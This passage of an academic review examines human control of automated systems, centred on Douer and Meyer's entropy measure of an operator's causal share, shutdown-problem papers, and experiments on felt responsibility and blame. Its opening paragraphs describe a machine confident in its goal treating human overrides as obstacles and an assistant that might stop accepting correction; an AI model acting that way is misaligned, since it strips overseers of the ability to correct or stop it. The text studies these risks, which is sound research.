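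*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws on a 2017 result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that when a person is not perfectly rational, a machine can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal orders. For example, a supervisor might panic and press the stop button while the machine is above a playground. But a machine will defer to people for the right reasons only if it is properly uncertain about its goal and treats their interventions as good evidence about it. If it treats its goal as settled, *The Veto Variable* argues, a human override only hinders it in pursuing that goal. The machine's confidence can therefore undermine human control even when its goal is a good one.

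*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) takes a more modest approach, requiring suitable shutdown behaviour only in specified circumstances. In those circumstances, a machine should not try to prevent shutdown requests, but it may encourage them, for instance if its own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This suits cases such as a system that runs an electricity network, which Carey and Everitt point out could be dangerous to switch off immediately. However, designers must then specify the circumstances correctly in advance, a difficulty that the ability to intervene was supposed to reduce.

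### When nobody knows the causal structure

Every result above depends on a model chosen beforehand. Halpern says that there is not necessarily a "right" model, and that a model with no variable for smoking can never identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. If a model of a van crash includes the operator's brake and the van's steering but leaves out last week's software update, the engineers who released the update will score 0. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because it shows people that they are really disagreeing about how the world works. That is true when both sides are trying to find out what happened, but after an accident each party has a reason to prefer a model that leaves out its own contribution.

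Even an agreed model may be too large to solve exactly. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) extends these methods to machines whose software controls physical equipment. In its version of degree of responsibility, each variable in a minimal set that causes a failure scores one divided by the size of the set. Calculating these scores exactly is intractable, so the method approximates them by sampling random events. This is practical when engineers have a good model of the machine to experiment on, but much less informative if the machine has kept learning since they built the model.

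The models also fix in advance what each agent can do. This assumption matters because Nayebi proves that if an adversary can modify an assistant in any way, no general procedure can determine whether the modified assistant will ever stop accepting correction. Checking is feasible over a limited number of steps, so an overseer could certify a system for that many steps and then check it again.

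## A statistical measure of the human share in outcomes

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies to a past event in which everyone's choices are known. An engineer designing an alarm or a weapon needs to know how much the operator will contribute on average over thousands of future decisions. For this purpose, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) introduces a measure, between 0 and 1, of the operator's share of causal responsibility for what the system does.

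They assume that meaningful human control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcomes. If this is true, a weapon whose operator has a share of 0 is not under meaningful human control, even if no missile is launched without her approval. A high share doesn't prove that control is meaningful, because the assumption gives only a necessary condition.

Douer and Meyer are mainly concerned about operators whose duties exceed their influence. Some lack the authority or the ability to stop the machine. Others can overrule it at any time but still hardly affect the results, for example because the machine is nearly always right.

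### Entropy and the formula

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone learns it. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The general formula is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of result x. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. No uncertainty remains if Y is a truthful report of the toss, while all of it remains if Y is the result of an unrelated toss.

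Douer and Meyer divide the work of a human-machine system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. The human, the machine or both may contribute at each stage. They define the human share as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system carries out. The Y variables are what the machine measured (Y₁ to Yₘ), what it concluded (Yₐ) and which action it selected (Yₛ). The numerator is therefore the uncertainty about Z that remains once all the Y variables are known. Douer and Meyer assume that the system has no random noise of its own, so they attribute all of this remaining uncertainty to the human. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about Z gives the human's share.

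Many systems only make a recommendation, Y, and leave the decision, X, to a person who has the final word. The action then always matches the person's decision, and the formula becomes:

Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

An investigator can calculate this from a long record of recommendations and decisions, without knowing how either the person or the machine reached them.

### A simple example

Suppose a machine recommends "strike" half the time and "hold" the other half. Its operator makes the final decision, and she is equally likely to depart from either recommendation. She therefore also strikes half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit and her share equals H(X|Y). If she agrees with the machine with probability a, her share is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

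| How often the operator agrees | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | about 0.47 |
| 99% | about 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |
| 0% | 0 |

An operator who overrules the machine one time in ten has a share of almost half. The formula measures how hard her decisions are to predict from the machine's recommendations, and a few unexpected decisions make prediction much harder. A manager who reads the share as the percentage of decisions she changed will therefore overestimate how often she intervenes.

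The operator in the last row overrules every recommendation and scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict that she will do the opposite. If she has discovered that the machine's labels are reversed, she is preventing a mistake every time, but she gets the same score as if she copied the machine.

The score is undefined for an operator who refuses every strike. Her decisions never vary, so both entropies are 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0.

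### An autonomous weapon

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or as "noise", meaning something that resembles a target but should not be attacked. An operator sees the classification and decides whether to attack. She also has her own evidence. For instance, she might see the object through a camera while the weapon detects its electromagnetic signature.

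Both of them can make mistakes, because their readings for targets and for noise form two overlapping bell curves. An observer's sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At the model's lowest value, 0.6, the observer can barely distinguish targets from noise, and at its highest, 3, can distinguish them well.

Each observer also has a decision threshold, β. With a threshold of 2.7, an observer classifies an object as a target only if the reading is at least 2.7 times as likely to come from a target as from noise. Douer and Meyer get this number by assuming that one object in five is a target, and that the difference between a right and a wrong decision matters two thirds as much for noise as for a target. The best threshold is then (0.8/0.2) × 2/3, or about 2.7. Many people would give much more weight to attacking the wrong object, but Douer and Meyer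 report that other values do not change their main conclusions, as long as the operator and the machine share them.

The operator knows how reliable the machine is and adjusts to that. She needs less evidence of her own to attack when the machine reports a target, and more when it reports noise.

Douer and Meyer prove that the human's share in the outcome falls as the machine becomes more sensitive and rises as she becomes more sensitive. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers, her share is below 20%, and when it is more than triple, her share is close to 0. When hers is more than triple the machine's, she is almost fully responsible. When the two are equally sensitive, her share depends on how good they are. It is 40–60% if both are good, because she gives the machine's advice and her own judgement similar weight. It is 60–80% if both are poor, because the machine's advice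 is not very useful and she relies more on her own judgement.

Under Douer and Meyer's settings, an operator with a sensitivity of 1 who works with a machine with a sensitivity of 3 has a share of only about 2%, although she makes the final decision on every attack. She overrules about 7 in every 1,000 of the machine's reports of a target and about 3 in every 10,000 of its reports of noise.

The model gives the same human share whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, because she receives the same information and makes the same decision in both cases. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are a misleading guide to how much people contribute.

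### When the operator and the machine have different priorities

Those results assume that the machine's designers and its operator want the same things. Douer and Meyer also varied the two thresholds separately. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is under 10% if the thresholds are similar, but 40–50% if one is more than ten times the other. When she is three times as sensitive as the machine, the difference between thresholds hardly affects her share, because she mostly ignores the machine.

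Suppose that the designers of the machine above care far more than the operator does about missing a target, and lower its threshold from 2.7 to 0.1. The machine still distinguishes targets from harmless objects as well as before, but it now reports 23% of harmless objects as targets, and only about 52% of its target reports are correct. The operator's priorities haven't changed, so she refuses about a third of the attacks it recommends. Because the recommendations are less useful to her, her share rises from 2% to about 43% by Douer and Meyer's formulas.

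Her results are worse with the second machine, even though her share is higher. She attacks 88% of the targets and 3% of the harmless objects with the first machine, but 82% and 11% with the second. She intervenes more because the machine no longer does what she wants, and her interventions correct only some of its errors.

The operator's influence, as this formula measures it, can rise when the machine's alignment with her goals falls. A regulator who required a high human share could therefore end up rewarding badly aligned machines, because an engineer could raise the share by making the recommendations worse.

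This doesn't refute the view that alignment gives people control when they brought it about. If the operator had chosen the threshold of 2.7 herself, she would have influenced every recommendation the machine made, but her share would still be 2%. A setting that never changes adds no uncertainty to the record, so the formula doesn't count her choice of it. For the same reason, it doesn't count the work of the engineers who built the machine or the decision of the commander who deployed it. It also wouldn't count the choice of the supervisor who set a drone's route in the morning and then watched it fly.

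The remaining 98% is the part of the outcome that an observer could predict from the machine's behaviour. The formula doesn't divide this share among the people behind the machine either.

### Single past events

A disciplinary panel usually has only one event to judge, which is not enough to estimate entropy. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for a single decision. It begins with the case of UBS, a Swiss bank that reported losses of over $2 billion in 2011 from one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. The case raises the question of whether it was fair to expect them to resign.

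The first measure concerns the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of how likely the danger was: one from the machine's information alone, one from the person's own information, and one that combines the two correctly. The person's contribution is:

D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, person)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap at all. If the combined estimate is close to the person's own and far from the machine's, the person supplied most of the information.

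The second measure is how reasonable the person's action was. It is 1 if they chose the action with the highest expected value, given what they knew at the time, and it falls towards 0 the worse their action was compared with the best one.

Douer and Meyer's abstract numerical example would fit a bank employee who dismisses a fraud alert. One transaction in five is fraudulent, and the alert system is somewhat more sensitive than the employee (2.0 against 1.5). The alert alone makes fraud about 72% likely. The employee has seen strong evidence that the transaction is legitimate, which alone would make fraud 1% likely. Together, they give a probability of 8%. This combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the alert system's and 0.16 from the employee's, so the employee supplied 79% of the information.

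In this example, a correct decision is worth 10, a false accusation −10 and a missed fraud −20. Dismissing the alert therefore has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, while acting on it has an expected value of −8.4. The transaction turns out to be fraudulent, but dismissing the alert still scores 1 for reasonableness. The employee made no mistake, even though they contributed most to a decision that ended badly.

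Separating a person's contribution from the quality of their decision is an improvement, because the average share does not show whether decisions were good or bad. Douer and Meyer do not calculate the figures for UBS, which would require knowing how often its system raised false alarms and how well its staff could detect fraud without the system.

Both measures have weaknesses. The 79% is how much the employee's evidence should have counted, so an employee who had the evidence on screen but never thought about it would get the same figure. Douer and Meyer accept this and describe the measure as a benchmark. Reasonableness depends on the person's own values, so an operator who gives no weight to civilian deaths could score 1 for a reckless attack.

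The score even depends on the units. In another of Douer and Meyer's cases, the two actions have nearly equal expected values, and the worse one scores 78%. If the bank counted its gains and losses in dimes instead of dollars, every payoff would be ten times as large and nobody's preferences would change, but the score would fall to about 9%. An investigator who uses the score needs a reason for choosing one scale over another.

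Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assign responsibility for single mistakes by asking who had the chance to prevent them. In their model, an AI decides by itself when it is confident and refers the case to a person when it isn't. For example, if an AI marks an essay wrongly without referring it, they hold the AI and whoever designed the referral rule responsible. A teacher is responsible only for the essays that reach her. This rightly protects people who had no chance to intervene, but it can be harsh on those who did. If the AI refers an essay that the teacher would have marked wrongly even when working alone, the researchers class the mistake as inevitable but still assign it to her.

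### Influence exercised and ability held

An operator who ignores the machine and decides by tossing a coin has an average share of 1. The machine's recommendations don't help predict her decisions, so the formula assigns her full responsibility. This is defensible as a measure of causal responsibility, since the results do come from her and the coin. But her control is clearly no more meaningful than that of a careful operator who follows good advice.

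The formula treats accidental errors in the same way. In the simple example, an operator who intends to follow every recommendation but presses the wrong button one time in ten has a share of 0.47, the same as an operator who overrules one recommendation in ten for good reasons. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their weapon results by assuming a rational operator, but it remains when the share is calculated from the records of real people.

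The opposite case is a competent supervisor who studies every recommendation and can veto any of them, but never needs to because the machine is always right. Her share is 0 because the formula measures only the influence people exercise, not their ability to intervene. A supervisor who approves everything unread also has a share of 0, even though only the first would stop the machine if it made a mistake.

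Douer and Meyer could reply that the competent supervisor contributed nothing, because the results would have been the same without her. That is a good answer as an account of her causal responsibility, but they also want to use the share to decide whether control is meaningful, and there it is much less convincing. By their premise, a supervisor would lose meaningful control of a machine once it no longer needed correcting, even though she could still stop it whenever she liked.

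They might also point out that real machines do sometimes fail, so the competent supervisor's share over a long enough period would be above 0, though tiny. If the machine in the simple example made one mistake in 1,000 recommendations and she caught every mistake, her share would be about 0.01. It would be the same whether the mistakes were trivial or would each have killed many people, because the formula doesn't include the severity of mistakes.

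Another difficulty is that the formula measures whether two sets of decisions are correlated, not whether one causes the other. Suppose a radiologist and a machine examine the same scans and are both always right. The radiologist never looks at the machine's results, and her own diagnosis decides the treatment. Her share is still 0, because anyone who knows the machine's diagnosis can predict hers. Yet the machine has no influence on the treatment in the sense of the causal models, because altering its diagnoses would not change the treatment.

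This kind of test could also distinguish the two supervisors. Their employer could occasionally insert a wrong recommendation, with the weapon disconnected, and see who objects. This would measure their ability to recognize wrong recommendations, which the ordinary record doesn't show.

Douer and Meyer argue that once machines clearly outperform people, designers will have to choose between removing the operator and limiting the automation. They fear that keeping an operator who contributes almost nothing would only satisfy regulations and expose her to unfair blame. They are right about an operator who has no information of her own and can't tell when the machine is wrong. But an operator who would catch a rare, disastrous error can have the same low share, and removing her would be a mistake. Before using the share to decide whether to keep an operator, an employer would have to find out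 which kind she is.

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, propose a measure that is closer to ability. It applies to people, robots and vehicles that share a space, and it counts the options each of them has left. An action is feasible if it doesn't lead to a collision. One agent's causal responsibility for another's path is the proportion of the other's feasible actions that it removes, compared with what would have been feasible if it had made the move people normally expect:

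(feasible if it had moved as expected − actually feasible) / feasible if it had moved as expected

In the main example, a robot turns across a pedestrian's path, leaving her with 30% fewer feasible actions than if the robot had kept its speed and direction. The robot therefore scores 0.3 for her path, and she scores the remaining 0.7. These scores do not depend on which of the remaining actions she takes, so a pedestrian who has plenty of room and chooses to stand still gets a different score from one who is trapped, even if both end up standing in the same place.

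This measure's scores depend on what counts as the expected move, which George and colleagues describe as an open question. The measure also treats every agent as able to accelerate and brake equally hard, so a van with broken brakes would count as able to stop. It doesn't account for what people know either, so a gap that the pedestrian hasn't noticed counts as one of her options.

Overdetermination is also a problem for the measure. If two vehicles approach a pedestrian from opposite sides and leave her no escape, each scores 0, because the other would have hit her anyway. Her own score of 0 shows that together they have removed all her options. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups.

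### Stable systems and ideal users

Douer and Meyer list several limits to their model. The formula assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that the probabilities stay the same over time, and that a long enough record reveals them. But operators get tired and learn from experience, and some machines learn too. They suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles. That would work for an operator who is getting used to a new alarm, but less well for a machine that keeps learning.

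The weapon results also assume that the operator knows exactly how reliable the machine is and combines its report with her own evidence perfectly. Douer and Meyer call this a best case, and they leave out stress, workload and fatigue. An operator who trusts the machine too much will contribute less than the model predicts, while one who overestimates her own skill will contribute more, probably with worse results. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the predictions with people's behaviour in the laboratory.

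The model also ignores time pressure, which undermines the claim that it makes no difference whether the operator is in or on the loop. Suppose the machine again recommends a strike half the time, and the operator agrees with every recommendation but responds too late to half of the recommended strikes. If she is on the loop, those strikes go ahead anyway, so the machine determines every outcome and her share is 0. If she is in the loop, her lateness cancels those strikes and her share is about 0.62. She makes the same judgements in both cases, but her slowness leads to deaths only when she is on the loop.

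*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) presents a model for decisions in which conditions change over time. Saad and Meyer find that a machine needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but that even a very sensitive machine is unlikely to sway a person who is also good at the task. The operator's causal responsibility depends strongly on changes in her own ability, such as those from fatigue, an effect they call a "Responsibility Cliff". A share calculated for a rested operator may therefore be far too high by the end of her shift.

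## Experiments on influence, felt responsibility and blame

Douer and Meyer's predictions describe an ideal operator. Real operators misjudge both machines and themselves, so the predictions need to be compared with what people do. Experiments can also measure how responsible people feel and how much others blame them, neither of which the formula includes.

### Predicted and actual influence

Douer and Meyer asked 60 students at Tel Aviv University to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and the student accepted or rejected it. Defective items (40% of the total) were taller on average than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. An automated system classified each item, and a small square turned red for defective or green for intact, but the student always made the final decision. Students gained a point for each correct decision,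 lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

Half of the students had an easy version of the task, with a sensitivity of 2.3, and half had a hard version, with a sensitivity of 1. Every student judged 100 items with an accurate system (sensitivity 2.3) and 100 with a less accurate one (sensitivity 1). Douer and Meyer used the entropy formula to calculate the students' share of influence from the students' decisions. The students also rated from 1 to 7 how much they had contributed and how much they had relied on the system.

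| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was close when the system was poor, but much too low when a less accurate student worked with an accurate system. These students gave their own judgement too much weight. Working with the system, they reached a sensitivity of 2.0. The system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy it. Much of their extra influence therefore came from mistakes.

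Across this experiment and a second one, Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages. A correlation shows only that two sets of numbers rise together, and here the predictions ranged from 12% to 87% while the measured shares ranged only from 43% to 85%. The model is good at ranking systems by how much influence people will have over the results, but much worse at estimating a weak operator's share of influence when the machine is excellent, which is the case that most worries Douer and Meyer.

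The students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed their measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94. It is harder to tell whether they felt more responsible than they should have, because a rating on a seven-point scale does not convert directly to a percentage. The less accurate students with the accurate system gave a rating of 2.5, which is roughly equivalent to 25%. This suggests that they felt they had contributed more than the 12% they should have contributed, but less than the 46% they did contribute. Their feelings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had influenced the results.

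These questions were about contribution. The same students were also asked whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process", and their average answer was 4.3, well above 2.5. They may have thought that someone can contribute little and still be responsible. But this question was also about people in general, so they may have judged others more strictly than themselves.

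The students earned about $12 each, plus a chance of winning another $29, and their mistakes hurt nobody. The "system" was a coloured square with preset error rates. A trained inspector might know from experience when to trust such a system, or might be more confident than the students and overrule it even more often.

### Operators and onlookers

Douer and Meyer (2020) gave the hard version of the task to 30 pairs of students in a follow-up study, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. One student in each pair made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. With the less accurate system, the active students had a measured share of 81%, compared with a predicted 69%. With the more accurate system, their measured share was 49%, compared with a predicted 12%. These figures are close to the earlier ones, so the excess influence in the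 first sample was probably not due to chance.

The follow-up also shows how much the excess reduced the score. When the accurate system reported a defect, the active students correctly overruled it for 38% of the intact items, but also overruled it for 15% of the defective ones. When it reported no defect, they rejected 30% of the defective items it had missed, but also 10% of the intact ones. At these average rates, a student would earn about 53 points per 100 items, compared with about 69 for copying the system every time.

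Both groups rated the active student's contribution on the same scale. The active students gave themselves 4.5 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the accurate one, while the observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1. The observers recognized that a person contributed less with the better system, but they underestimated how much less. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may similarly blame operators who were right to trust a machine. This warning goes beyond the data, because the observers rated contribution, not blame, and their average rating was only slightly higher than the active students' own. The difference was not statistically significant.

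*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) provides stronger evidence for the warning, though from only five people. The study took place in a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full container as empty. Alerts are still right about 99.975% of the time, while operators estimated that they remembered correctly which containers were full 90% of the time.

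Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels. Climbing to check an empty one costs about 750 shekels in lost production. Even when the operator suspects a container is full, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2%, so flushing it costs about 11 shekels on average and checking it costs about 748. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a share of 0.

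Douer and colleagues described an incident to five employees in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the man in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers.

Douer and colleagues compare this to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain what other people do by their character and overlook their situation. But the supervisor's reason was that, in the story, the supervisor on duty had filled that container half an hour earlier and the operator could have called him. The model includes only two actions, flushing and climbing. By its figures, a phone call that cost less than 11 shekels would have been worth making whenever the operator had doubts. The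 share of 0 is correct for the two actions in the model, but the operator could also have called, so his colleagues may have been too harsh without being entirely wrong.

### The feeling of control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome the sense of agency. They can measure it directly, by asking people how much control they felt, or indirectly, typically by having people press a key and estimate the delay before something happens. People who feel that they caused the effect tend to perceive the delay as shorter than it was, which is called intentional binding.

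Automation can weaken or strengthen this feeling. Tiebosch's master's thesis, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), reviews the main experiments. In 2012, Berberian and colleagues asked people to resolve conflicts between aircraft routes by choosing a new heading, setting it and executing it. Automation took over the choice first, then the setting, and finally everything. People's sense of agency weakened on both kinds of measure as automation took over more of the task.

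Wen and colleagues found the opposite in 2015. Participants used a keyboard to move a dot around a screen. In some trials a computer helped by not carrying out many of their commands, and people generally felt more in control with this help. Inoue and colleagues found in 2017 that assistance still had this effect when people knew about it. In a 2021 experiment by Ueda and colleagues, people used a joystick to follow a moving target, and both their performance and their sense of agency improved as automation increased.

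Tiebosch explains the difference by the fit between what the machine does and what the person intends. The aircraft task removed people from the decision, whereas the assistance with the dot helped them do what they were trying to do. He takes this as support for the tracking condition. His argument has an unstated premise, added here as step 2:

1. People feel more in control when a machine serves their intentions, even if they have less direct control over it.
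2. Feeling in control is good evidence of being in control.
3. So a machine that serves people's intentions can be under their control even if they have less direct control over it.

Step 2 is doubtful. In a virtual-reality experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, which Tiebosch also cites, the display halved the visible error in people's movements. They felt more agency over the object they were moving, although what they saw no longer matched where their hands were. If an inaccurate display can strengthen the feeling of agency, that feeling is weak evidence of control, whether control means being able to intervene or having a system that responds to one's reasons.

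It is also hard to know whether the fit with people's intentions caused the feeling of agency, because assistance that fits what people want usually improves their performance too, and people feel more agency when they do well. Tanimoto and colleagues found in 2017 that operators of remote-controlled construction machinery felt much less agency when automation pursued the goal for them than when it helped with the machine's path. Tiebosch suggests that the operators had a different way of reaching the goal in mind. Tiebosch may be right, but if every increase in agency counts as evidence of good fit and every decrease as evidence of a hidden misfit, no result could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would need to record what people intend before the machine acts.

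Measuring the sense of agency is still worthwhile, because people who feel uninvolved may stop paying attention, but it can't replace testing whether they could stop the machine. In a 2018 driving experiment by Victor and colleagues, people using partial automation were worse at avoiding accidents even with their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked about responsibility directly. Their 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the last flight, every action led to a crash.

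People who could only accept or reject a single action felt less morally responsible than people who had two, four or six actions to choose from. They also felt that they had caused less and known less. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so it seems to matter whether people have a choice at all, but hardly how many options they have. People with a single action rejected it only about 3% of the time. Faas and colleagues call their decision a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not save the drone.

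People with several options felt more responsible for the final crash, even though no action could have prevented it. This could mean that people feel more responsible when they appear to have a choice. But people with several options also made more mistakes in the first nine flights, while those with a single option were always given the correct one. When people with several options answered the questions at the end, they may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented.

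### Whom observers blame

In most experiments on blame, people read a short story about an accident and rate everyone involved. These ratings measure people's judgements, which may be wrong. They can still matter in practice because an operator has to live with the judgements of colleagues, the public and sometimes a jury.

Observers generally blame a supervisor more if she had a chance to intervene. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), participants judged the supervisor of an AI or robot more responsible when the machine was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They judged everyone else connected with the machine more responsible when it was autonomous.

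*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) distinguishes more levels of supervision. In its first experiment, 260 people read about an AI system that gave a hospital patient too low a priority, after which the patient died. In one version a nurse had to authorise each of the system's decisions, in another she could step in when necessary, and in a third she had no control once the system was running. People rated the nurse almost the same in the first two versions. When she had no control, her ratings differed from both by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

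So these readers did not distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Douer and Meyer's model also gives the human the same share of responsibility in both positions, but the difference matters to a real nurse who is too busy to respond in time. Someone reading a story at leisure may not appreciate how little time the nurse had.

Observers may even blame people who they know had little chance to act. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, published in 2022, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they blamed the driver, the car and the manufacturer, and to rate how well the driver could have taken control. The participants recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

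This may be unfair, but the question asked how far each was "responsible for the accident". A participant might have meant that supervising the car was the driver's job, or that she was at fault earlier for letting her attention wander. Neither judgment blames her for failing to do something impossible in the last second. To find out which they meant, the researchers would have had to ask separately about her duties, her earlier choices and her last chance to brake.

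### Judging cause and judging blame

People can give similar answers to separate questions about cause and blame. In one condition of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a person to make money and the person independently decides to hack banks. On average, participants rated the person 92 as a cause and 94 for blame, and the AI about 25 for each. They also rated the person's ability to foresee the result at 80 and the AI's at 32. In another condition, the AI specifically tells the person to hack bank accounts, and participants again rated the person higher than the AI for both cause and blame.

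The nearly identical ratings don't show whether people use a single judgement to answer both questions, because the hacker clearly caused the theft and clearly deserved blame. A better test would include someone like the dispatcher who innocently sends a van down the street where it crashes. If people rate him high as a cause but low for blame, they are judging cause and blame separately.

Some questionnaires make it harder to separate influence, responsibility and blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people read about two team members who assess loan applications, one of whom may be an AI. They use sliders to show which member the outcome depended on, which was more responsible and which should take most of the punishment. These questions are worth asking separately, but the study treats all three as measures of "responsibility attribution". Each slider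 also runs from one team member to the other, so participants can't say that both were fully responsible or that neither was.

Separate ratings avoid this restriction and can show whether people treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed a party that had violated a norm more than one that had conformed, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. This result is closer to Mu and Najib's shares than to Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, under which two officers can each score 1. It does not show that the shares are morally correct, since a manufacturer's recklessness does not excuse a nurse who was also reckless.

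People may also shift some responsibility to an adviser without punishing the person who took the advice any less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision-makers who had received advice from a human or an AI. They rated responsibility on a scale where higher numbers put more of it on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the rating was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. This difference was statistically significant but tiny, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared when the decision-maker ignored the advice. Participants did not punish people less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

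### Override power and goal fit

If the ability to override a machine is different from having it share one's goals, an experiment should be able to vary one without changing the other. Faas and colleagues varied people's power to choose, but their AI always recommended the action most likely to save the drone, which was the participants' goal.

Douer and Meyer did the reverse in their second laboratory experiment. Thirty students did the hard version of the inspection task with two systems of equal sensitivity (2.3). One had the threshold that best suited the students' payoffs. The other had a threshold so low that it caught 99.6% of defective items but also reported 65% of intact ones as defective. The students could overrule both systems. Their predicted share was 12% with the system that suited them and 73% with the other, and their measured shares were 43% and 85%. They also felt they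 had contributed more with the badly suited system (4.2 against 2.3).

Poor alignment therefore increased people's influence, as the model predicts. However, the students also rated the badly suited system as much worse at telling intact items from defective ones (3.6 against 5.9), although both systems were equally good at it. They apparently mistook different priorities for a lack of ability. This makes it impossible to tell whether they overruled the system because its priorities differed from theirs or because they thought it was bad at telling the items apart.

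The second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* comes closest to varying both. The researchers gave 520 people the hospital story with the nurse in, on or out of the loop, and with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions either met or not met. Whether the system met the conditions made no significant difference to ratings of the nurse, but people held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible when it did not meet them. These effects were fairly small, explaining about 2% and 3% of the variation that other factors did not account for, though the researchers call them pronounced.

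This suggests that observers judge an operator mostly by her chance to intervene, and the people behind the system by how well they designed it. But the story varied tracking and tracing together, so people may have blamed the board either because the system did not respond to human reasons or because nobody at the hospital understood it. The story also did not vary what the nurse wanted.

No published experiment seems to vary the power to override and the fit of goals independently while holding everything else constant. A suitable one could use a simulated delivery drone. Before the flights, each participant would rank priorities such as speed, low noise and distance from houses. The researchers would then assign participants at random to one of four groups:

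| | Drone follows the participant's ranking | Drone follows the opposite ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop button works** | Can override, goals fit | Can override, goals conflict |
| **Stop button is disconnected** | Cannot override, goals fit | Cannot override, goals conflict |

All the drones would need equally good sensors and the same number of dangerous faults, and the researchers would have to tell participants this so that nobody mistook different priorities for incompetence. They should also tell participants whether the button works. A separate version could leave some participants with a false belief about whether it works, like the operator whose stop button has a broken cable.

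In these four groups, the company would set the drone's priorities, so a match with the participant's own priorities would give the participant no influence. Participants in two more groups would set the priorities themselves, one group with a working button and one without. Comparing these two groups with those whose drones happened to share their priorities would show whether alignment matters in itself or only when the participant brought it about.

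The researchers could measure influence directly by rerunning each flight without the participant's commands or settings and comparing the results. They would ask participants separately how much control they felt, how much they had contributed and how much they were to blame. Observers would watch recordings and rate cause, knowledge and blame, also separately. Some accidents should follow from a reasonable decision and others from a careless one, because otherwise cause and blame would again vary together.

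If observers care only about the ability to intervene during a flight, they should blame people who had a working button and failed to use it, whatever the drone's priorities were. If they think alignment matters in itself, they should also blame people more when the drone shared their priorities, even if those people had neither chosen the priorities nor been able to stop the drone. If they care about influence of any kind, shared priorities should increase blame only when the person had set them. The results would show which philosophical account is closest to ordinary judgement, but they wouldn't prove that account true, since observers can be mistaken.

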